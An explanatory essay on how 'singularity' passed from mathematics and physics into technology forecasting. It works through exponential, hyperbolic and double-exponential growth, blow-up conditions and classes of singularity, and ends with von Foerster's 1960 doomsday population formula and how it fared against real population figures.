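# What "singularity" means in mathematics and physics, and why exponential forecasts do not contain one

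## How the word came to be used of technology

The technological singularity is a claimed future moment or period when technological change, usually through artificial intelligence, breaks with all earlier experience. People who expect one disagree about when it will come, how long it will last and whether it will be good for humans. They also disagree, less openly, about what the word means, because it was borrowed from mathematics and physics, which use it differently. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or is undefined, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. In physics, it is the place at the centre of a black hole (a region whose gravity lets nothing out) where Einstein's general relativity stops describing space and time.

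Many forecasts that use the word rest on neither of these. They rest on exponential growth, usually in computing.

### Growth rate, doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The growth rate of a quantity is the proportion by which it grows per unit of time. An economy that produces 100 units this year and grows at 2% a year will produce 102 next year and 104.04 the year after, where the extra 0.04 is growth on the first year's growth. If the rate stays constant, the growth is exponential, and the time the quantity takes to double is also constant. At 2% a year this doubling time is 35 years, so the economy produces about 200 units a year after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows at the rate g reaches x₀(1 + g)^t after t years, and its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

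On an ordinary scale, this curve looks nearly flat for a long while and then seems to shoot up. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances up the axis represent equal multiplications rather than equal additions, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 400 to 800. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, so it appears as a straight line, steeper for a higher growth rate. The base-ten logarithms of the economy's output at the four dates are 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, a rise of 0.3 every 35 years.

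Every stretch of the straight line looks like every other, so no date on it stands out. The line also has a definite height at every date, however distant. If the economy doubled every year instead of every 35 years, a single unit would become about a billion in thirty years, which is enormous but finite. An exponential trend therefore has no singularity in the mathematician's sense, and it takes some history to explain how the word came to be associated with such trends.

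### An obituary in 1958

The earliest text that everyone in this literature goes back to is *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memoir of the mathematician by Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in human life. This progress, he wrote, seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

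Ulam gives the singularity only one sentence before turning to von Neumann's sense of humour, and it is unclear which of them chose the word. Ulam puts quotation marks around von Neumann's remark in the preceding sentence, a fear that people might one day lose interest in science, but not around the sentence about the singularity. Later writers credit the word to von Neumann, and he may well have said it, but the surviving record is Ulam's summary of their conversation.

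The vocabulary is certainly mathematical. "Essential singularity" is a term of complex analysis for a point near which a function takes almost every value, and Ulam's readers, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, would have known it. A page later he says that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation is another term from the same field: a procedure for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined, which singularities can obstruct. Put side by side, the two phrases suggest a picture in which a forecaster carries the past forward by its own logic until he comes to a point where that no longer works. Ulam does not join them up himself, though, and it would be easy to read too much into a pair of mathematicians' pleasantries. (The continuation did not always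 work for von Neumann either. Ulam reports that he thought a calamity soon after the Second World War extremely likely, and that he was wrong.)

A black hole is a much less likely source, since physicists generally adopted that name only in the late 1960s. Still, Ulam's sentence does not use the mathematics straightforwardly, because nothing in it becomes infinite. He writes of a point in history "beyond" which the present way of life cannot continue, and the definition of an essential singularity contains no such idea. So from the start, most or all of the word's meaning came from ordinary worries about the future, even though the name probably came from mathematics.

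In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines more intelligent than any human would design even better machines, but he did not call it a singularity.

### Vinge's black hole

The modern use comes from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In a 2001 interview, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in January 1983, in a short opinion column for the magazine *Omni*. He later listed the column in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his university web page, as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

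The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the central passage in its entry for *Singularity*. Vinge writes that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own. When they do, he says, history will have reached "a kind of singularity". He compares this transition to the "knotted space-time" at a black hole's centre, which is just as impenetrable, and expects people to be unable to understand the world that follows.

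The simile comes openly from physics. It carries over one property, impenetrability, meaning that a person outside cannot see in. Strictly, the event horizon, the boundary from inside which no signal can escape, hides the centre of a black hole from outside view, so the simile conflates the centre with the horizon.

In the passage, Vinge considers the future impenetrable because something cleverer than humans will be in charge of it. He mentions no growth rate or curve. His immediate concern was science fiction, which he wrote himself. He says the singularity makes it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to hold back progress so that the world stays intelligible.

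The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, introduces Vinge's metaphor with a line from Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down". Hawking was writing about matter falling into a black hole. Out of context, though, the part about prediction is very nearly Vinge's thesis, which helps explain why a novelist would want the physicists' word.

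### No black hole in 1993

Ten years later, Vinge gave the idea its standard form at a symposium near Cleveland, which the NASA Lewis Research Center co-sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA printed the paper in the proceedings, *Vision-21* (1993). The paper mentions neither a black hole nor an event horizon, although most later writers cite it and many of them remember it as a comparison with a black hole.

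In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defines the term by reference to models. He calls the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a lightly reworded version of the essay that circulates online, has "our old models".) Neither version mentions a black hole. The definition is close to what physicists say about a singularity, that a theory has reached the limit of what it can describe. It would fit a loose account of a mathematical singularity about as well, and Vinge does not say which he means. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that science-fiction authors had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", which keeps the idea of impenetrability from his 1983 description but not the astronomy.

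Vinge does use one simile from physics, taken from the study of gases. He writes that the Singularity, like the shock in a compressible flow, moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed. A shock is the thin front that forms in air when something moves through it faster than sound. In the idealised equations, the pressure jumps at the front. Mathematicians count this as a singularity because the smooth solution fails there, but the pressure on either side is finite. Ulam records that von Neumann worked on shocks during the war, though Vinge doesn't make that connection.

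This paper also brings in exponential growth, both as evidence for the forecast and as a description of what happens afterwards. Computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely because of that trend Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that the change that followed would be, from the human point of view, "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

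The two uses of "exponential" do not match. The hardware curve is exponential in the exact sense, with a constant growth rate, a constant doubling time and a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Vinge, by contrast, argues that superhuman intelligence will speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". If each generation multiplies ability by the same factor in less time than the one before, the doubling time shrinks. Such growth is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, and it may or may not reach infinity on a definite date, depending on how fast the times shrink. So "exponential" in "exponential runaway" seems to mean only "extremely fast". A reader who takes it literally will conclude that a steady trend becomes a runaway if it goes on long enough. In Vinge's argument, the runaway comes only after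 a machine can do the work of improving machines.

After quoting Ulam's sentence, Vinge comments that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of "normal progress", whereas for himself "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches. He also describes how the Singularity might fail to happen if engineers cannot automate the design work and the hardware curves level off, resulting in a golden age that is also the end of progress. In the 2001 interview he likewise called von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing" as his own. Both men thought the future would become unknowable, but Vinge's reason was that technology would have made something smarter than a human. Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that watching the field gave him the feeling of seeing "not a trend, but an avalanche".

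Later retellings have not kept these distinctions. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, a press digest, carries an account in which the 1993 essay compares the coming moment to the singularity "at the edge of a black hole". The comparison comes from the 1983 text, which refers to the centre of a black hole. On the popular blog Singularity Weblog, *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* has von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of "a looming event horizon in human history", followed by Ulam's sentence, which does not mention a horizon. These errors are minor in themselves, but a reader who meets the idea in these versions will think that the black hole was there from the beginning and that the argument depends on it. Vinge's fullest statement of the idea does not mention a black hole.

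### The word joins the trend

While Vinge was insisting that the Singularity meant superhuman minds, other writers had begun to use the word for rapid technological change. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character explains that the Singularity will come when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us", and refers the listener to Vinge. The explanation doesn't involve greater intelligence, so it is closer to Ulam's use of the word than to Vinge's. By 1994 a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* was treating talk of "the Singularity" as an illness whose sufferers find microelectronics and genetic engineering obsolete. In *The Spike* (1997), Damien Broderick expected an unprecedented upheaval around 2050, or perhaps 2030. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction collects all of these examples. Its definition covers both uses, describing the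 singularity as the point at which innovation radically transforms society, and especially the point at which artificial general intelligence surpasses human intelligence.

Vinge explained his choice of the word in the notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. From mathematics he takes a place where "some regularity property is lost", which is "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". From physics he takes a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. In each field he chose the looser sense of the word, and he seems to have known it. His reading list includes a 2001 paper by Johansen and Sornette on a literal "finite-time singularity" in world population and economic indices, where the quantities become infinite on a particular date. He remarks that they come upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

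Vinge wrote this explanation twenty-two years after the *Omni* column, so it is weak evidence of what he had in mind in 1983, when the printed simile drew only on physics. It is good evidence that by 2005 he was not prepared to defend an infinity. In the same notes, he asks his audience to assume that the exponential improvement in computation continues for another few decades, and then asks what it will make possible. His answer is creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. He gives the name "Technological Singularity" to that transition, not to the exponential growth that leads up to it.

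Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, published *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* in the same year, and his book attached the word to exponential trends in the public mind. Kurzweil's singularity still involves superhuman intelligence, but his argument for it rests on the trends. Vinge's singularity in 1983 was the reason why extrapolation fails, whereas Kurzweil used extrapolation to date the singularity to 2045.

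The predicted event also became more gradual. Vinge classes Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", by which Vinge means a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may never agree on. A singularity in an equation has an exact location, and the centre of a black hole more or less does too, but a soft takeoff has neither an infinity nor a sharp edge. The exponential trends behind it pass through 2045 as smoothly as they passed through 2005, so the choice of 2045 has to come from something other than the shape of the curve.

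## Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date

Some growth curves do reach infinity on a definite date. A quantity that equals 50/(50 − t) after t years is 1 at the start, 2 at year 25, 10 at year 45 and 50 at year 49. It grows without limit as year 50 approaches, and at year 50 the formula divides by zero. The formula alone sets that date, without anyone having to choose an important level.

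Mathematicians call year 50 a singularity of the formula. They also use the word for points that behave quite differently, and the differences matter for what von Neumann could have meant.

### Removable singularities, poles and essential singularities

A function has a singularity at a point where it has no value or stops being smooth, although it behaves well nearby. The full theory concerns functions of complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. These numbers correspond to points on a plane, so each has neighbours in every direction, not only to its left and right. The open textbook *A First Course in Complex Analysis*, under *Classification of Singularities*, sorts isolated singularities (those with only well-behaved points near them) into three types.

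Some singularities are only gaps in a function's definition. The function (e^x − 1)/x, where e is about 2.718, gives 0/0 at x = 0. But its value is 1.052 at x = 0.1 and 1.005 at x = 0.01, and it approaches 1 from both sides of zero. Defining its value at zero as 1 fills the gap, so this is called a removable singularity.

As x approaches a pole from any direction, the size of the function grows without limit. The standard example is 1/x at zero, which is 100 at x = 0.01 and −100 at x = −0.01. A pole is a relatively mild kind of infinity because multiplying by a power of x cancels it, since x times 1/x is 1. The textbook's example, 1/z⁴, needs four factors of z, so its pole has order four. A function has a pole exactly where its reciprocal has a zero.

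An essential singularity is an isolated singularity that is neither removable nor a pole. The function e^(1/x) has one at zero. At x = 0.1 the function is about 22,000, and at x = 0.01 it has 44 digits before the decimal point. At x = −0.1 it is about 0.000045, and it shrinks towards zero as x approaches zero from the negative side, so it has no limit at zero, finite or infinite.

Émile Picard proved that, on the complex plane, a function takes every complex value, with at most one exception, infinitely often in any disc around an essential singularity, however small. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto give the exact places for e^(1/z), which equals w wherever z = 1/(ln w + 2πin), with n any whole number and ln the natural logarithm. For example, it equals 5 at a distance of about 0.15 from zero (n = 1) and again at about 0.00016 (n = 1,000). The one exception is zero, which e^(1/z)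 never equals.

### Whether von Neumann meant the technical term

Ulam's report of the conversation already contained the words "essential singularity" in his first draft of the obituary. He sent this draft to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, on 30 December 1957, saying that he had written it in haste. The institute's archives hold it in the file of letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Its sentence about the singularity has the same wording as the printed version, but a nearby figure of speech has "analytic prolongation" where the journal has "analytic continuation", the usual English term. Somebody therefore corrected the mathematical vocabulary in this part of the text and left "essential singularity" alone, which is slight evidence that Ulam wanted mathematicians to read it as a mathematical term, though not evidence of what von Neumann said.

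In the blog post *What is a singularity?* (Backreaction, 2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder takes von Neumann's phrase in its full technical sense. Her example is e^(−1/x). As x falls to zero from the positive side, the function goes to zero and so do all its derivatives (its slope, the rate of change of its slope, and so on). The standard way to extend a function from a single point uses a series built only from its value and derivatives there. Here they are all zero, so the series wrongly gives zero for positive x as well. On her reading, von Neumann was talking about a breakdown of predictability.

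The example fits Ulam's sentence badly, though the reading is attractive. The function e^(1/z) goes to zero only from the negative side, and from the positive side it goes to infinity. A quantity that flattens out as it nears zero is also an odd picture of "ever accelerating progress", which is what Ulam says the conversation was about. The word "beyond" is hard to explain too, because an isolated singularity is a single point, and a path on the complex plane can go around it. The function is well behaved at both 1 and −1.

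The simplest curve for accelerating progress is a hyperbola such as 50/(50 − t). It has a pole at t = 50, which is a different kind of singularity from an essential one, so a mathematician thinking of that curve would have had no reason to write "essential". Perhaps the adjective means little more than "fundamental", though it also sounds technical.

### The power-law equation

Mathematicians say that a solution blows up when it becomes infinite at a finite time. De Pablo (2006) recalls in *An Introduction to the Problem of Blow-Up* that such solutions at first seemed to be pathological examples, useful mainly for showing how strong a theorem's assumptions had to be. They turned out to describe, at least up to a point, real processes such as thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up a reaction that produces more heat.

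The equation that most models of accelerating growth start from is

dx/dt = k x^r

In the equation dx/dt = k x^r, dx/dt is the speed at which x increases, k is a positive constant and r is the feedback exponent. Doubling x doubles the speed if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2. The growth rate, which is the speed divided by x, is k x^(r−1), so it stays constant when r = 1 and rises with x when r is greater than 1.

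To solve the equation, put everything that involves x on one side and everything that involves time on the other:

x^(−r) dx = k dt

Integrating both sides from t = 0, when x = x₀, gives ln x − ln x₀ = kt for r = 1. This is exponential growth, x = x₀ e^(kt).

For r above 1, the same addition gives, after some rearranging,

1/x^(r−1) = 1/x₀^(r−1) − (r − 1)kt

The right side is a straight line that slopes down as time passes, so it reaches zero on a definite date. The left side can be zero only if x is infinite. Setting the right side to zero gives the date:

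t* = 1/(k (r − 1) x₀^(r−1))

Since k x₀^(r−1) is the growth rate at the start, t* is 1 divided by the product of (r − 1) and the starting growth rate. By this formula, a quantity now growing at 2% a year with a feedback exponent of 2 would reach infinity in 50 years.

For r = 2 the solution is x = C/(t* − t) with C = 1/k, which is hyperbolic growth. De Pablo's introductory example is this case with k = 1, where a quantity that starts at a becomes infinite at time 1/a. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is about AI systems that help to build their successors. Ord calls the growth hyperbolic for every r above 1, though strictly the solutions for values other than 2 are powers of a hyperbola.

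When the exponent r is below 1, the quantity does not reach infinity in finite time. An exponent of 0 gives a straight line, and an exponent of 1/2 gives a quadratic curve, which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential.

### An example that starts at 2% a year

Let x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02 per year. Growth then starts at 2% a year for any exponent, and only the feedback differs.

| Year | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 2 |
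|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 45 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 2.87 | infinite |
| 250 | 148 | 1,024 | none |
| 450 | 8,103 | 10 billion | none |
| 500 | 22,026 | infinite | none |

With r = 2, the first doubling takes 25 years. By then x is 2, so the growth rate is 4%, and the next doubling takes 12.5 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the sum 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … gets arbitrarily close to 50 but never passes it as terms are added. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit before year 50. After ten of them, x is 1,024 and about 18 days remain until year 50. After twenty, x is just over a million and about 25 minutes remain.

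With r = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. The doubling times are 33.5 years, 31.2 years, 29.1 years and so on, and their sum approaches 500 years. With r = 1, every doubling takes 34.7 years, so the sum grows without limit.

The date is very sensitive to the exponent. An exponent of 1.5 gives year 100, and 1.01 gives year 5,000. But after 50 years, the curve that reaches infinity in year 500 is only about 5% above the one that never does. Errors in measuring something like economic output or computing ability could easily be that large, leaving a forecaster unable to tell whether the date is year 500 or there is no date at all.

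De Pablo says that the equation loses its sense at the blow-up time t*, and that the solution exists only up to then. The formula 50/(50 − t) still gives values after t*, such as −50 at year 51, but they don't describe the growing quantity, because no continuous solution of dx/dt = 0.02x² leads from 1 to −50.

A finite-time singularity can occur without the quantity itself becoming infinite. De Pablo mentions du/dt = 1/(1 − u), where u stays finite but its rate of change becomes infinite. Starting from zero, u reaches 1 at time 0.5, and the solution ends there. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, count this as a singularity alongside blow-up to infinity, so a capability that stops at a finite level could still qualify.

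### The general condition for a date

The growth law need not be a power of x. Suppose the speed of growth is any positive function f of the present size, so that dx/dt = f(x). A quantity of size x then needs a time of dx/f(x) to grow by a small amount dx. Adding up these times all the way from the starting size to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to infinity

Suppose a quantity x grows at the rate f(x). If the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting size to infinity is finite, the quantity reaches infinity after a time equal to that integral. Otherwise, it never reaches infinity in a finite time. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits this result to W. F. Osgood, who proved it in 1898. For f(x) = 0.02x² and a starting size of 1, the integral is 50, so the quantity reaches infinity at time 50. For f(x) = 0.02x, which gives exponential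 growth, the time needed to reach size x is 50 ln x, which grows without limit as x increases.

The result assumes that the function f is regular enough (roughly, without jumps or vertical stretches) and positive at and above the starting size. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) sets out both assumptions.

Even strongly accelerating feedback doesn't guarantee a blow-up, since the starting level may be too low. Suppose something drains the growing quantity at 3% a year, so that dx/dt = 0.02x² − 0.03x. A quantity that starts at 1 at first gains 0.02 a year and loses 0.03, so it shrinks towards zero. One that starts at 2 at first gains 0.08 and loses 0.06, so it grows and becomes infinite at about year 46, instead of year 25 without the drain. De Pablo describes the same effect for heat in a body that a reaction warms and the surroundings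 cool. Kaplan proved in 1963 that, for a large class of reactions, the temperature blows up if it starts high enough.

Whether the condition holds also depends only on what happens at very large x. Suppose the quantity in the example follows r = 2 until it reaches 1,000, about 18 days before year 50, and then keeps the growth rate it has reached, doubling about every 13 days. Its growth is then exponential and, though very fast, never reaches infinity. Up to 1,000, its history is identical to that of a quantity that reaches infinity about 18 days later. Ord concludes that, without a strong assumption about the form of f, measurements over a finite period can neither establish a coming singularity nor rule one out.

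Jafari and colleagues give a version of this result that doesn't require the exact growth law. If a quantity's growth rate is always at least k x^r, with r above 1, the quantity becomes infinite no later than the t* of the power-law equation. This is more useful than an exact formula, because nobody knows the exact law for anything as messy as technology. But the condition still has to hold at every size up to infinity, and no data can cover that range.

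### Faster than every exponential, with no date

In the power-law equation, all super-exponential growth ends in a blow-up. It is tempting to think that this holds generally, and that a growth rate which keeps rising must lead to an infinity sooner or later. It doesn't. The counterexample is

dx/dt = k x ln x

The growth rate is now k ln x, which rises with x and eventually exceeds any fixed value, so x overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach size x is proportional to ln(ln x), plus a constant. This double logarithm grows very slowly, reaching only about 5.4 when x is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, but it grows without limit. The integral to infinity is therefore infinite, so x stays finite at every date.

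The equation is easiest to solve by following L, the logarithm of x, instead of x itself. The growth rate of x is dL/dt, so the equation becomes dL/dt = kL, and L grows exponentially. x is therefore an exponential of an exponential, which is double-exponential growth. With k = 0.02 and a starting value of e, x = e^(e^(0.02t)), and the growth rate again starts at 2% a year. (A starting value of 1 would never grow, since ln 1 = 0.) x is about 15 at year 50 and 1,618 at year 100. It has 24 digits at year 200 and 9,566 digits at year 500, but it is still finite.

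Its doubling times also shrink towards zero. The first four are 26.3, 17.2, 12.8 and 10.2 years, and the hundredth is about six months. But they shrink too slowly to add up to a finite time. Later on, the nth doubling takes about 50/n years, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes every number. Shrinking doubling times therefore don't prove that growth reaches infinity on a definite date, because that depends on how quickly they shrink.

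A doubling time that falls linearly reaches zero on a definite date. In the example with r = 2, the doubling time is always half the time remaining until that date: 25 years at the start, 12.5 at year 25 and 2.5 at year 45. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's lecture slides *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018) use this fact to read a singularity off a plot of human doubling times. The slides mistakenly give the double-exponential formula as the solution of dN/dt = α exp(βN), in which the speed of growth is exponential in the size. The solution of that equation actually blows up at time 1/(αβ exp(βN₀)), where N₀ is the starting size. The double exponential results when the growth rate rises exponentially with time, which the slides describe correctly in words.

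Ord gives a more everyday example of growth that keeps speeding up without a singularity. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is about 1,300-fold in a year. A reader who knows only the power-law equation would wrongly conclude that this growth is hyperbolic.

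He also found that Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the technological singularity, had already chosen an equation without a mathematical one. In a published exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec in 2003, Kurzweil preferred x ln x to powers above 1 because it avoids the infinity, and he thought that long-run data already showed double-exponential growth. He wrote that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

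There is little room between exponential growth and blow-up, judging only by the formulas for the growth rate f(x). *Numerical integration of blow-up problems* (2017) states that blow-up requires f(x)/x to tend to infinity, and that it is enough for f to grow like some power of x above the first. (The requirement holds when f(x)/x settles to a limit, finite or infinite. A function with very narrow dips could violate it and still blow up.) Between these two conditions lie x ln x, then x ln x ln(ln x), which gives triple exponential growth, and so on. In each of them, raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes x reach infinity on a definite date. Ord thinks the gap is narrow but not negligible. The two factors in x ln x could have separate causes, for example if x counts researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the total grows.

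Accelerating growth can end in an essential singularity, the term von Neumann used. An example is the law dx/dt = 0.02 x (ln x)², which is just past the border between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity on a definite date. Starting from x = e, its solution is e^(50/(50 − t)), which becomes infinite at year 50. Apart from a change of scale and starting point, this is e^(1/z), the textbook example of an essential singularity. At year 45 it is about 22,000, while the hyperbola with the same starting size, initial growth rate and date of reaching infinity is about 27.

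Most solutions of the power-law equation do not end in a pole. They do so only when 1/(r − 1) is a whole number, which gives a pole of order one for r = 2 and of order ten for r = 1.1. For r = 3 the solution is proportional to 1/√(t* − t). The square root changes sign when followed once around t* in the complex plane, so the solution is not single-valued and analytic on any disc around t*, even with t* itself removed. The usual classification of singularities does not apply to such points, according to lecture notes on the *features and properties of analytic functions*.

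### The change-of-variable test

Hyperbolic growth, x = 1/(t* − t), becomes infinite at t*, but its reciprocal, t* − t, is a straight line that falls by one unit a year, reaches zero at t* and continues below zero. This suggests testing any predicted infinity by checking whether another reasonable measure of the same thing stays smooth through t*.

Suppose a machine fails ten times in one year, then eight times the next, then six, four, two and none. The average time between failures is 1.2 months in the first year, then 1.5, 2, 3 and 6 months, and in the last year it is infinite. The infinite value means only that the machine has stopped breaking down. The reciprocal of this average, the failure rate, cannot fall below zero as t* − t can.

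Ord uses mean time between failures in the same way, comparing it with the percentage of answers that an AI system gets right. The mean time between failures goes to infinity on the day the percentage reaches 100%. He argues that the time horizon is a similar measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but a system could have that and still completely lack other abilities. Physicists call an infinity that comes only from the choice of variable a coordinate singularity. The best-known example is at the edge of a black hole.

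Taking logarithms does not remove a blow-up. If x passes every number before t*, so does ln x, though it passes each one later. Ord calls two measures similar if one can grow without limit only when the other does, so similar measures either all blow up on the same date or none do. Their growth can otherwise differ. Exponential growth in x is linear growth in ln x, and double-exponential growth in x is exponential growth in ln x. Whether progress is super-exponential can therefore depend on the scale, while the existence of a blow-up depends on it much less.

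The feedback exponent is not robust in this way. Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate it from benchmark scores, and they claim that it does not change under "any strictly monotone rescaling of individual losses", where a loss is a measure of error on one benchmark. This is not true in general. A quantity that grows exponentially has an exponent of 1, but its logarithm, which is a strictly monotone rescaling, grows at a constant speed and has an exponent of 0. Even adding a constant to the scale changes the measured exponent at any finite size, although it does not change whether or when a blow-up occurs.

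A weakness of the change-of-variable test is that a variable that passes it can always be found. For x = e^(50/(50 − t)), the reciprocal doesn't work. It is e^(−50/(50 − t)), which is Hossenfelder's function with the time remaining as its variable, and it flattens out to zero with every derivative zero. But 1/ln x is (50 − t)/50, a straight line. Every growth law that meets the blow-up condition has such a variable, the integral of 1/f from the present size to infinity. This integral equals the number of years left, so it falls by one a year and passes smoothly through zero.

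So the existence of a smooth variable proves nothing by itself, and we need an independent reason to think that it measures what matters. We have such a reason for the machine, because a count of failures is at least as natural a measure as the time between them. There is no obvious reason of this kind for a population. One over the number of people is a valid number, but it reaches zero only if the number of people is infinite.

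## What a predicted infinity says about the real thing

The best-known published blow-up date for a real quantity is for the world's population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) gives the population as about 8.3 billion.

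So the forecast failed. But it took decades to fail, and for part of that time the formula did better than most professional demographers.

### The doomsday equation

Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. The growth rate falls as numbers rise, and the population levels off, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who worked on feedback and control, thought that this might be wrong for creatures that can talk to each other. Such creatures form coalitions, and he and his co-authors suggested that a large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger population would then be better at staying alive, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people N:

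(1/N) dN/dt = a₀ N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are positive constants. This is the power-law equation with a feedback exponent of 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for every positive k, so the equation always has a blow-up date. Its solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" uses 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, excluding apparent duplicates. A least-squares fit of the three constants gives t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹, and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The curve typically differs from an estimate by about 7%.

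Since k is so close to 1, the formula is very nearly a plain hyperbola. The population in any year is about 179 billion divided by the number of years left.

The fit is too imprecise to single out a day. The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. He also pointed to the error of five and a half years either way, which gives a range from 2021 to 2032.

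Von Foerster and his colleagues defended their extrapolation on the grounds that their data ran to 1958, so they had to go only about 4% further in time to reach the blow-up. But within that 4%, the predicted population rises from 2.8 billion to infinity. They also ran the formula backwards, for fun, and it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers at the time estimated that the universe was 24 billion years old.

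### The formula against the population

The table compares the formula at the middle of each year with present estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For a generation, then, the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the articles that *Science* went on to print about the subject. James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" appeared in July 1975, when the population was about 12% above the curve. Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" appeared in 1987, when it was about 6% above.

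According to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s and began to fail around 1993. The table is consistent with his account.

The real growth rate fell below the formula's rate in about the mid-1970s, before the population itself fell behind. In a hyperbola the growth rate is about one divided by the years left before the predicted infinity, so the formula requires 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.9% in 1975, 2.5% in 1987 and 3.7% in 2000. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper's publication, and has mostly fallen since. In 1987, when Umpleby found the population ahead of schedule, it was growing at about 1.8%, below the required 2.5%.

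The formula's growth was too slow for the 1960s, because medicine and sanitation had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, and too fast afterwards. These errors partly cancelled, since the extra people added in the 1960s offset the slower growth that followed. A check on the size of the population therefore could not reveal the change for a while. The growth trend had changed about twenty years before the population departed from the formula's curve, and half a century before the date predicted for the infinity.

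### Letters, and a defence

*Science* printed two batches of letters responding to the paper in 1961. Some researchers called its conclusions absurd. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), critics complained that the model ignored practical limits on how quickly people can reproduce.

This objection can be made exact, because a hyperbola's doubling time is half the time remaining until it reaches infinity. In the middle of 2025, with a year and a half remaining, the hyperbola gives a population of 120 billion, which would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

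"'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" appeared in April 1962 as the authors' reply. A projection extends a trend under a stated condition, and a forecast includes the further claim that the condition will hold. The original paper's subtitle states its condition, predicting an infinite number of people only if the population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

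*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) responds to a retrospective that *Science* had just published. Rocha argues that von Foerster wrote tongue in cheek and never expected a literal doomsday. He reads him as saying that some social or biological control would appear and hold the population down.

This seems about half right. The 1960 paper ends by asking for such a control, a "peoplo-stat", and discusses how to get one. But it also claims that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and says its readers' great-great-grandchildren will have enough to eat but will be "squeezed to death". I doubt many readers in 1960 took all of it as a joke.

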